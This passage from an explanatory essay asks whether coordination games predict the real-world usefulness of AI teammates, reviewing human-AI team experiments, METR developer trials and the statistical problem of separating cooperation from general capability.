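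Part of the drop may have come from losing a familiar partner. The study compared these teams with teams that stayed together, so it doesn't show how large the drop would have been if another person had joined instead. The quick recovery fits this explanation. However, 84% of participants preferred their human teammates, and people also trusted the team less and made less effort.

If the game is a guide, a person working with an AI should produce slightly less than two people, at least at first. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested something similar in advertising. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI on ads for a think tank's annual report. The AI could write text, choose and generate images, and send messages in the same workspace. The teams made 11,024 ads, which the researchers ran on the social network X, where users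 saw them about five million times.

Teams with an AI made 50% more ads per worker. This is consistent with the game result because the two studies count output differently. If only people count as workers, a person with an AI made about 25% fewer ads than two people did together. In the Mario game, the team's 8% loss in that first round likewise means 84% more ingredients per person. In both studies, a person with an AI produced less than two people together, but output per person rose.

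The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't cover most of what a company would want to know about the ads. Teams with an AI wrote better text, and teams of two people chose better images. Better text brought more clicks and better images lowered the cost of each click, so the ads performed about equally well overall. People working with the AI delegated 17% more work than people with a human partner, made 62% fewer direct edits to the text and sent fewer messages to build rapport. The Mario game could not have shown these differences, because its players couldn't hand over work by message.

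A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble came closer still to ordinary work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes how 791 professionals spent a day developing products for their own business units, alone or in pairs, and with or without AI. The best proposals went to senior managers. People who worked alone with AI produced proposals as good as those of pairs without it, so in this experiment AI made up for not having a colleague from the first day. People who used AI also reported more positive emotions than those who worked alone without it.

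Someone relying on the Mario game would have wrongly expected an initial loss here. But the AI systems were completely different, and the game required players to avoid colliding with a partner several times a minute, which developing a new shampoo does not. The emotional results don't directly conflict, because the game players compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the professionals' emotions improved relative to working alone.

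All three experiments measured what happens when AI joins a team, and none ranked several AI systems. They can show whether a game correctly predicts the direction of AI's effect on a team, but not whether the game would help a company choose the best system.

Ju and Aral cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies. This figure has the same limit. It doesn't show that people and AI cooperated well, because a person who just copies a more accurate AI will also improve. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, participants answered 46% of questions correctly without AI and 74% when the AI gave advice and explained it, but the AI alone would have got 75%.

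### Trials with software developers

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has run some of the best-known trials of AI at work. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) gives the results of the first trial and of a larger one that began in August 2025.

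| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial covered more than 800 tasks, but METR considers the results unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made these problems worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates.

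These refusals show that some developers valued AI enough to turn down paid work rather than do it without AI. Overcooked studies don't produce such evidence because participants have to play with the partner they are given. But the refusals also show why the better test is hard to run, because once people rely on an AI, it is difficult to find out how they would do without it.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less dependable. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers had misjudged the effect of AI before. METR also suspects that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

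METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compares two AI models, which avoids the problem of having people work without AI. In its pilot study, people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. The researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

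This design ranks AI models by how much they help people with a demanding task, which is half of the direct test. Researchers could complete the test by adding more models and scoring them all in a coordination game. With only two models, random game scores would identify the better one half the time, and the newer model could be expected to do better anyway.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose more than the amount of finished software. With AI agents, the main bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The companies chose when to adopt the tools, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial. Still, it suggests that a game meant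 to predict how useful a coding agent will be should include checking a partner's work.

### General capability as a rival explanation

If a study found that the agents with the highest game scores were also the most useful at work, the reason could be that the game measures cooperation or that those agents are more capable at everything. If capability explains the result, an ordinary benchmark would predict usefulness just as well, and the game would not help someone choose between two equally capable agents.

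Capability alone can produce a high correlation. If it has a correlation of 0.8 with game scores and 0.8 with results at work, the game and work will have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if the game reveals nothing else. To see what the game adds, researchers can calculate a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between game and work, and a and b are their correlations with capability, it is

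(r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

With an observed correlation of 0.7, the partial correlation would be only 0.17.

This calculation assumes researchers can measure capability perfectly. Suppose the game adds nothing beyond capability, so the correlation between game and work is 0.64, and a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with true capability. The benchmark will then have a correlation of only 0.64 with both game and work, and the partial correlation between game and work, controlling for the benchmark, will be 0.39. The game will seem to measure something beyond capability, even though the whole effect comes from an imperfect benchmark.

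Kumar and colleagues' controls could easily have this problem. In their data, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scores 62.2 on the mathematics test, while the 9-billion-parameter version scores only 51.2. The larger model does better on both other tests, so the mathematics scores probably contain error. The researchers acknowledge that a hidden difference in capability could explain the link between the games and the reports.

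Comparing a model with itself is a better way to rule out general capability as the explanation. Kumar and colleagues did this by telling some agents to think about what the other players believed and wanted. The instruction moved play 3.5% of the way from the selfish outcome to the best joint one. It also made reports slightly more complete, by 0.023 on the scale from 0 to 1, but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality. However, the effect on play was so small that even a strong link between games and work might not have shown up in the ratings.

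There is good evidence that how well people do with an AI depends on more than the AI's capability. The AI in the Mario experiment was better than nearly all the human players, but teams did worse when it joined. Chatbots that could name the right medical condition from a full description were much less useful to people who asked incomplete questions. Dell'Acqua has studied how recruiters work with AI of different quality, and the AI Institute at Harvard Business School concludes that companies should treat the joint performance of people and AI as a goal in its own right.

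Some game behaviour also varies for reasons other than capability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 language models in 38 games. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size or reasoning ability did.

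Coordination games, in which everyone wants the same thing, separated the models much less than the prisoner's dilemma did, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. Small differences at work or in the game could easily change a ranking based on these scores. But the prisoner's dilemma measures willingness to give up a gain, which Overcooked doesn't require.

Results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Cooperation rose from 8.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A company that chose a model based on its game results would have to test it again after every update.

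As general-purpose models have improved, it has become harder to tell how much of a coordination score reflects general capability. In Chirra and colleagues' study, the strongest models wrote the programs that cooperated best with unfamiliar partners, and those models would probably also be the most useful at work.

Research on human teams suggests a way to test this. Weidmann and Deming (2021) studied how to separate what a person contributes to a team from that person's individual skill. For AI, researchers could score every agent and every person working alone. They could then assign each agent at random to many people and predict each team's result from the individual scores. If an agent's teams regularly beat the prediction, the agent contributes something beyond its individual skill. The researchers could then check whether the same agents' teams beat their predictions both in the game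 and in real work.
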